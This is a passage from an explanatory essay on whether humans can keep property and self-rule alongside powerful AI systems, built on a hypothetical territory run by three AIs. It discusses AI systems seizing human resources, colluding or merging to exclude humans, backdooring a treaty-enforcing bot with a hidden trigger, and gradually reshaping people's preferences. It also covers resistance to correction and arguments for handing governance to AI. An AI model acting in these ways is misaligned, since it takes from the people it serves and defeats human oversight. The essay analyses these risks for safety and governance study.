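Another argument might apply even when people have nothing to sell. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AI systems will have reason to protect human property if the same law protects their own. A system that considered robbing people would think "first they came for the humans", an allusion to Martin Niemöller's lines about people who stayed silent while the Nazis arrested others, and would worry that it could be next. A may be the strongest system today, but someone could build a stronger one in three years, and A would then want a firm rule against taking from the weak. In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (AXRP, 2026), he adds that AI systems would come to rely on the property system and find it extremely valuable.

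Suppose A, B and C take the people's 40 gigawatts and divide them equally, which raises A's supply from 20 gigawatts to 33.3. Before the theft, A had a 10 per cent chance of losing everything to a later system, so it would keep 18 gigawatts on average. The theft makes A worse off only if the precedent raises that chance above 46 per cent.

Robbing humans might not give AI systems reason to fear being robbed themselves, because a later system could see the two as quite different. Slavery in the United States lasted for generations alongside secure property and working courts for white people. Slaveholders had little reason to fear that they would be enslaved next, because the law distinguished people by race. Distinguishing humans from machines would be at least as easy. Assadi points out that even the Soviet Union came to accept limited property rights, but this shows only that complex economies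 need such rights, not that everyone in them must have them.

Robbing one group does sometimes hurt others. Salib and Goldstein quote a history of the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the wealth of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants couldn't recover what an imprisoned merchant owed them, so they became reluctant to trade with anyone in Portugal. People might therefore be safer if they owed money to A, owned shares in B's mines and rented land to C, since robbing them would then disrupt the systems' own businesses.

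Even so, A may have better ways to protect itself from a stronger successor than setting a good example. It could stop anyone from building one, or ally with B and C.

### A small share of a very large total

People would be a less tempting target if they held very little compared with everyone else. This is one attraction of Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, which would leave humans 0.01 per cent of all resources. By the earlier calculation, the systems would gain nothing by seizing that share if the attack wasted even 0.01 per cent of all resources. A system that cared about people only slightly might also be willing to give up that much for them.

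The compromise depends on enormous growth. Today, 0.01 per cent of the territory's power would be 10 megawatts, or one watt for each of the ten million people, and 0.01 per cent of its land would be 10 square kilometres for them all to share. The power supply would have to reach 400,000 gigawatts, about 20 times the world's current energy use, before 0.01 per cent of it equalled the 40 gigawatts the people have now. The amount of land on Earth won't grow. A workable version would have to guarantee people what they already have and apply the small percentage only to new wealth, much of which might come from space.

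Bostrom and Shulman see a plausible case for giving each person at least a quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources. For eight billion people, that comes to a total of 0.0008 per cent. They think the case for giving existing humanity a much larger share, such as 10 per cent, is weaker but still plausible.

Both sides have the most reason to accept such a compromise before they know who will be stronger. Suppose each side has an even chance of ending up with everything, and a 0.01 per cent share is 90 per cent as good for humans as having everything. The compromise then guarantees humans 90 per cent of the best result, instead of a coin toss between everything and nothing. But once the AI systems have clearly won, they would gain nothing by giving up the 0.01 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom say that the harder task is to stop either side from trampling the other afterwards.

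The proposed majority of digital minds that want to uphold the deal raises the sceptic's dilemma again, because somebody would have to build minds that care about people. Building them may still be easier than making A, B and C trustworthy. If a few of these minds turned out badly, the rest could restrain them, as long as they didn't all share the same flaw.

The arrangement would also have to last through more upheavals than any constitution has. Bostrom and Shulman warn that wars, revolutions and seizures of property could come at digital speed. If a society of digital minds has one upheaval a century by its own clock and runs a thousand times faster than humans, people will face one about every five weeks, or 800 in an 80-year life. If human rights had a 99 per cent chance of surviving each upheaval, their chance of surviving all 800 would be about one in 3,000.

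### Treaty bots

AI may also make agreements more durable. A *treaty bot* is an AI system that enforces an agreement between parties who don't trust each other. Because it can be copied exactly, its commitment need not fade from one generation to the next. Bostrom and Shulman think many treaty bots would need at least human-level intelligence so that they could enforce agreements that depend on judgement. For example, the people might let B mine a hillside on condition that it did no serious harm to the river. The bot would control B's pumps, decide what counted as serious harm, and switch the pumps off if necessary.

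Both sides would first have to trust the bot. They could build it together in a way that both understood, but Bostrom and Shulman point out that this fails if one side can't detect flaws that the other has hidden. B could write a bot that guarded the river for ten years and then ignored all pollution once the water meters showed a particular series of numbers. Human inspectors would be unlikely to find this flaw.

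Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less capable side could design the bot and the more capable side could inspect it. The people would then not have to worry about B hiding tricks in the bot, and B could check for any of theirs. But this works only if the people can build a clever enough bot. A bot that understood rivers less well than B might not recognise the harm B was doing.

The people could avoid the problem by making agreements that need very little judgement. For example, a gauge and a switch could enforce a rule that B's pumps stop when the water level in the wells falls by a metre, and human engineers could build and check both devices. B could still poison the water without lowering its level, so simple rules would leave gaps. For agreements that need more judgement, the people could ask C to inspect a bot that B had built, provided C had no secret deal with B.

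The bot also needs enough power to enforce the treaty, which makes it dangerous if it goes wrong. Bostrom and Shulman would put automated security forces under the joint control of several groups in society. They note that the technology could make tyranny permanent, just as it could minority rights. If the people signed a bad treaty in the first year, a bot that worked perfectly would keep enforcing it indefinitely.

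### Agreements that leave people out

A, B and C could use the same technology to make agreements with one another. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, responds to the idea that AI systems would need human law in *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*. It says that AI systems could coordinate without including humans. The systems might build a single successor that represented all their goals, or fuse their minds. One AI might also gain such a lead that it controlled the world alone and had no equals to make rules with.

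Wei Dai has argued that AI systems may coordinate much more easily than humans do, for example by merging. A, B and C could build a new system, D, whose goal was a weighted sum of their own, like the shared machine that Critch and Russell describe. They would then hand over their power plants, mines and forests to D. They wouldn't need to trust one another afterwards, because D would pursue the goal they had agreed on.

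People would find it hard to join such a merger, since nobody can write down their goals precisely or prove that they have stated them honestly. The systems might not need people to join. They could take people's land and power first and then merge, after which no system would need to fear the others doing the same to it.

The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people can readily prevent collusion between AI systems that answer questions for them. People can use many systems with different training, knowledge and tasks, stop them from communicating freely, and have some check the others' work for mistakes. To collude in deceiving people, the systems would all have to tell the same lie without knowing what the others would do, and a single honest answer could expose it.

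A plot among AI systems is much harder to keep secret when there are many of them and each decides independently whether to reveal it. If each of ten systems has a 20 per cent chance of revealing a plot, independently of the others, the plot stays secret about 11 per cent of the time. With three systems, it stays secret 51 per cent of the time. If all ten are copies that make the same choice, it stays secret 80 per cent of the time, the same as with one system.

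Drexler's argument is convincing for systems that people consult briefly and keep apart. It is weaker for A, B and C, because there are only three of them, they have lasting goals, and they have to communicate constantly to run the power grid. But people could still reward them for informing on one another. If C thinks a plot to take the people's 40 gigawatts has a 60 per cent chance of success, its one-third share is worth 8 gigawatts on average. The people could offer C 10 gigawatts for exposing the plot in time and still have 30 left. C would have to believe that they could stop the plot and would then give it the 10 gigawatts.

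It also matters who gets better tools for cooperation first. Bostrom and Shulman note that companies could use such tools to form cartels and block regulation, while a state with the same tools could control the cartels. If A, B and C learned to make binding agreements before the territory's government could detect and punish collusion, the government might never catch up.

### A simulated government of AI agents

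Researchers have begun to test how constitutional rules affect groups of AI agents. *Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) simulated a society of 17 agents, made up of a prime minister, four legislators, ten citizens, a news outlet and a mediator. Each run lasted ten legislative sessions and included a 40 per cent budget shortfall and a water shortage. The researchers gave the agents traumatic pasts and hidden agendas, then measured how often their language suggested a grab for power, such as proposing to ban a minority party from a debate.

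| Rules | Power-seeking score | Policies passed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak constitution, free debate | 1.85 | 2 |
| Constitution with explicit principles, free debate | 0.92 | 6 |
| Constitution with explicit principles, AI mediator | 0.45 | 9 |

The constitution required legislators and the executive to include minorities, state trade-offs openly and put public welfare first. The researchers put these principles in the agents' instructions, so the lower scores may mainly show that the agents talked as instructed. A system could still take the people's land while speaking politely about minorities. Srinivasan and Patapati acknowledge that their score can miss subtle manipulation and that they ran each set of rules only a few times.

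The simulation also didn't test whether strong agents keep their agreements with weaker ones. To find out, researchers could let agents trade with a weaker party for thousands of rounds, give them a chance to seize everything it owned, and tell some of them that a stronger agent would soon arrive.

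## Whether represented humans still govern themselves

Thirty years later, A, B and C have kept every agreement. The ten million people still have their 40 gigawatts and 70,000 square kilometres, and the January blackouts have stopped. Marta's delegate hasn't misread her in a decade. She is healthy and has everything she needs, but she can't name one large decision in those thirty years that a human made. Political philosophers have several tests for whether her government lacks something.

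### Four tests of authority

The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as *non-domination*, meaning that nobody else has an uncontrolled power to interfere arbitrarily in a person's life. The power matters even if nobody uses it. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel at any time. On Pettit's account, a state can tax and police people without dominating them only if they share control over it equally.

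A has never cut off Marta's electricity, but it could. B and C might stop it, which makes a cut less likely. But Marta has no control over B and C either, and the three together could do as they liked, so their rivalry alone doesn't make her free in Pettit's sense. It would help more if human engineers could restart the power stations without A.

On a strict reading of this standard, hardly anyone is free, since nine million of the people could always gang up on the other million. It's more useful to ask how many obstacles to interference exist and how many of them the people control.

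John Rawls argued that political power is legitimate only when those who hold it follow a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, for reasons open to everyone. The 60,000-page power contract does not necessarily fail this standard, because Rawls applied it mainly to the constitution and basic questions of justice, and a constitution can be short. Anyone can understand a rule that no person's supply may fall below 4 kilowatts, but it is difficult to determine whether the contract complies with that rule.

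Joseph Raz's view gives more support to A's authority. He holds that an authority is justified when people do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. Marta already has reason to keep her patients alive. If more of them survive when she follows A's instructions about ventilators, A has authority over how she uses ventilators, even if she can't understand its reasoning. C might have authority over flood defences in the same way, but neither would gain authority over the rest of Marta's life.

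David Estlund calls it the expert/boss fallacy to think that people who know better therefore have a right to rule. A doctor may be certain that Marta drinks too much and still have no right to empty her cupboards. With three AI systems, superior knowledge doesn't settle which one would be the boss, because A and C could agree on every fact about the upper valleys and still choose different uses for them. If the people elected A to decide, its right to do so would come from the election.

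### Rulers whom nobody can follow

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that Pettit, Rawls and Raz all assume, without stating it, that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Citizens can't endorse a reason they don't understand, contest an interference if they can't tell that it's arbitrary, or judge an authority's record without some way of assessing it.

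Rost applies six tests to existing institutions and then to an imagined superintelligence. The superintelligence sincerely tries to do its job under a limited mandate that people can suspend and must periodically renew, but it still fails four of the tests.

| Test | Question | Existing case | Result for the superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does it have a defensible right to rule? | Secret risk scores in American sentencing | Fails, and a remedy needs new theory |
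| Accountability | Does it have to explain itself, and can anyone punish it? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress, though Rost calls this contested |
| Non-domination | Can people contest and control what it does? | The European Commission | Fails, and a remedy needs new theory |
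| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government can't? | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Can the rest of government carry on if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better design might help |

The subsidiarity failure can happen without bad intentions. A might begin by running only the grid. Voters see how well it does and give it the water pumps, then heating, then housing. During a flood it takes over the roads, and afterwards parliament approves the takeover because the rescue worked. Each step is reasonable and lawful, and after 20 years parliament has little left to decide. Warnings from lower-level bodies may not slow this much. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected that a draft EU law on collective action overstepped the EU's role. The Commission withdrew the draft,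 but said this was because it lacked political support in the Council, where the national governments sit.

Rost also argues that safeguards that normally back each other up would fail together. A central bank that explains its reasoning badly may still have to answer to legislators who can replace its governor. If each of three independent safeguards misses a serious fault one time in five, all three miss it less than one time in a hundred. But if all three depend on the same overseers understanding the same system, they could all miss it one time in five.

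People already live under experts whom they can't check, which seems to count against Rost. Few voters, for example, could tell a good interest-rate decision from a bad one. Rost replies that the gap in ability is limited in these cases. Legislators with economists on their staff can see whether inflation is on target and question the central bank's governor about it. A long court judgment may be difficult, but a diligent reader can follow it.

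That reply shows only that somebody has to be able to check the experts. In the territory, C could check A, or people could use a chain of AI systems, each slightly less capable than the one it checks, down to one that human engineers understand. One dishonest system could break the chain, so it's less secure than a committee of economists.

People can also judge some experts by results alone. For example, they can count a chess program's wins without following its reasoning. This works where results come quickly and often, and where everyone agrees what a good result is. Electricity meets those conditions fairly well, but flooding a valley doesn't, because it happens once and nobody sees what the alternative would have been like. Rost similarly suggests that an AI system's authority may have to stay within areas where people can assess the outcomes.

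Even there, a clever ruler can influence the measures people use to judge it. If the law judged A by the number of hospital blackouts, A could prevent them by letting care homes lose power instead. Parliament could add care homes to the measure, but then something else would suffer. Eventually A might be the only party able to tell whether the measures captured what people cared about.

Rost considers the complaint that tests from democratic theory were bound to fail a ruler that no human can understand, and replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. This defends the tests, but Rost still assumes that no human could understand the imagined system, A. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score whose formula was a trade secret, as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. A person could have understood that formula if it had been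 disclosed. If A's reasoning is also hidden but understandable, better tools for inspecting AI systems could reveal it, and Rost accepts that the legitimacy failure would then be a technical problem.

The case of three systems is also somewhat better than the one Rost analyses, as the paper acknowledges. If A breaks down, B and C can keep the country running, unless they both run in A's data centres. Rival systems can also expose each other's abuses, but the people would still need some power of their own to act on what they learned.

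### The case for handing over

These may be the wrong tests. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions because they could make them much better. Developers can build AI systems with moral aims, whereas humans did not evolve to be good. The systems could also be far more intelligent than people, and fast enough to respond to dangers that develop too quickly for a parliament.

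Much of the support for the argument comes from history. Nearly every past society tolerated something monstrous, such as slavery or judicial torture, and it would be suspicious if ours did not. Bentham's Bulldog expects most future minds to be digital, and fears that human voters will ignore their suffering as they now ignore the suffering of wild animals. This is a problem for any scheme that represents human interests. The people of the territory could vote to run C's 20 million copies in misery to save electricity, even if every delegate and advocate did its job perfectly.

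Advice might not be enough to prevent that, because people often ignore moral advice that would require them to give something up. Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto over AI decisions to a beginner's veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. As for the loss of democracy, people already hand decisions to elected representatives, and few object that children can't vote. Humans could keep control of the solar system while AI systems decided what to do with the rest of the universe.

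Before the handover, people would need strong evidence that the systems weren't hiding other motives. The systems would have to be better at philosophy than the best humans, have stable preferences, and remain willing to revise their values for good reasons. They would prove themselves on smaller tasks, such as running a company, and then serve for a time as advisers on larger ones. Governments might also require leading models from different companies to agree on a plan. An early handover should include a legal way for humans to take power back.

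Requiring A, B and C all to agree would protect people from a scheme that benefited only one of the three, but not from a scheme that divided the people's land among all three.

The chess comparison is weaker than it looks because chess players agree on what winning is, while people in the valleys disagree about what to aim for. Bentham's Bulldog replies that the systems could discover the moral truth if there is one, and otherwise work out a compromise between the values people would hold after careful reflection. But somebody has to confirm that a system is good at philosophy before trusting its answer. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers, though they disagree with one another and might not be able to grade work far beyond their own.

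The case for handing over control also depends on how bad human rule would be. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that an unguided future would have less than a tenth of the value of a good moral compromise, which in turn would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible world, so an unguided future would have less than 1 per cent of the best world's value. If a successful handover achieved the best world and a failed one achieved nothing, a 2 per cent chance of success would be enough to justify the gamble. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't propose gambling at such odds, since people can wait for better evidence. If human rule were worth half as much as the best world, the chance would have to exceed 50 per cent, so someone who thinks human rule would go fairly well has much less reason to hand over.

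### Provided for but powerless

The scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo has met people in San Francisco who regard handing control to AI as one of the better outcomes. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an engineer at a large AI company who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He didn't prefer this, but thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo warns that people would become "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction they no longer decided. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there, or at what point most of humanity would have consented.

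A referendum could supply the consent of everyone alive to vote in it, but a permanent handover of power would also bind later generations. Teslo makes this point, as summarised in EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026), and adds that people who had given up oversight couldn't know whether the system was still acting in their interests. Marta's grandchildren would need a way to take power back that still worked when they were old enough to use it.

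Two weeks later the AI companies were arguing about this in public. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should give superintelligent systems some power to decide. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that it makes sense for people to drive much less once the cars are safer than human drivers.

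Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the report's account of his views the same day. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimate government or people's right to rule themselves (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He distinguished letting AI govern people from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's earlier writing that he supports a handover.

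Whatever Amodei believes, the distinction is sensible but would be hard to maintain in practice. Running the power grid is usually just a task, but on a cold night when there isn't enough power, whoever runs it decides which homes go without.

In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that opponents of a handover have a workable plan. He thinks every alternative he has seen, except not building superintelligence, is worse than a handover or would not last long.

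Most Americans appear to dislike the prospect of being governed by AI. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 adults about futures that AI companies present as successes. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 68 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions and 59 per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Two-thirds also turned down a blissful life like that of a well-kept pet dog, with little role or control, according to *Rule by AI* (Koenfucius, 2026).

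Some caution about the pollster is reasonable. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, accused an earlier Blue Rose survey of leading with its most alarming result and testing a political advertisement with a baseless claim about job losses.

Wording can also push answers the other way. Rasmussen Reports (2025) reminded people that many Americans are unhappy with their government, then asked whether they favoured taking power from most human lawmakers and giving an advanced AI system authority over most policy decisions. Forty-one per cent were in favour and 49 per cent against. The respondents were 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39, according to The Christian Post's *Survey*, so the result may reflect their age as well as the question.

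People seem warier when a decision concerns an individual. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 adults in summer 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make unsupervised final decisions on matters such as hiring, loans or parole, though 34 per cent would let it assist with hiring.

In a Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries, about 37 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. But participants also strongly preferred AI help that let them reach their own informed choices. Many people apparently draw Estlund's distinction, since they can think that AI would decide better and still not want it to decide.

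### When rulers shape what people want

Respondents in all these surveys had to imagine a life they hadn't lived. People who grew up with it might like it very much, and A, B and C would have had decades to influence their preferences.

The effect could be gradual. Suppose that 60 per cent of the territory's people want to keep the upper valleys free of mines, and that A supplies most of their news. Each month, one in a hundred of those who want to keep the valleys free of mines changes their mind, and none change back. After 19 months they are a minority. The delegates and parliament accurately report and count the new preference, and B gets its mine with the people's consent. A could have brought this about without lying or even intending it, because if people reward it for keeping them satisfied, it can succeed by changing what satisfies them.

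Bentham's Bulldog points out that values change anyway over long periods, and that it would have been terrible if the ancient Egyptians had fixed theirs for everyone who came later. Still, not every change is equally acceptable. People have more reason to distrust a change that suits whoever supplied their information. But A might have changed their minds by telling them something true about the mine, so they need to find out whether their new preferences survive in conditions that A doesn't control.

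*Independent advice* could provide such a test. The territory could choose 4,000 people at random and give half of them a year of news and advice from suppliers with no connection to A. If 60 per cent of that half still wanted to keep the valleys, compared with 49 per cent of the others, the 11-point gap would be far larger than the three points or so that chance could easily explain. The true effect would probably be larger than the measured one, because people in the independent group would still talk to neighbours who got their news from A. The result would show that A had moved opinion, but not that it had misled anyone. An advocate could then present each group with the best case against its own view and see who changed their minds again.

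Independent advisers may become hard to find. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. Advice would then have to come from other AI systems, and B would be a poor source of it on mines.

*Periods of review* proposes that A's authority lapse unless people vote to renew it. A review every ten years would come too late to catch a change that took 19 months, so the territory might need one every year on important subjects, with a record of what people had wanted before. The vote would also reveal little about what people wanted if rejecting A meant losing electricity. To check whether people could manage without A, human engineers could run the hospitals' power supply without it for a week each year. If the engineers failed, people would know that they could no longer refuse to renew A's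 authority, even if the constitution allowed them to.

Roman dictators could serve for at most six months, and Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days. Rost notes that their society expected them to step down and could punish them if they didn't. A might have no comparable reason to stop when its term ended.

The *right to leave* would let Marta move to a district that humans governed themselves, taking an equal share of the people's resources with her (4 kilowatts and 0.7 hectares). If leaving were this easy and almost nobody left, it would be fairly good evidence that people accepted the arrangement. If leaving meant giving up modern medicine, staying would be much weaker evidence. A could also have taught them to fear life outside, so the territory might offer everyone a year in the human district at 18, so that they could try both before choosing where to live.

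Leaving would reduce A's power over Marta only if the three systems couldn't prevent it or punish her for it. The human district would still share its groundwater with B's mines, and its residents would need some way to stop B from pumping their wells dry.
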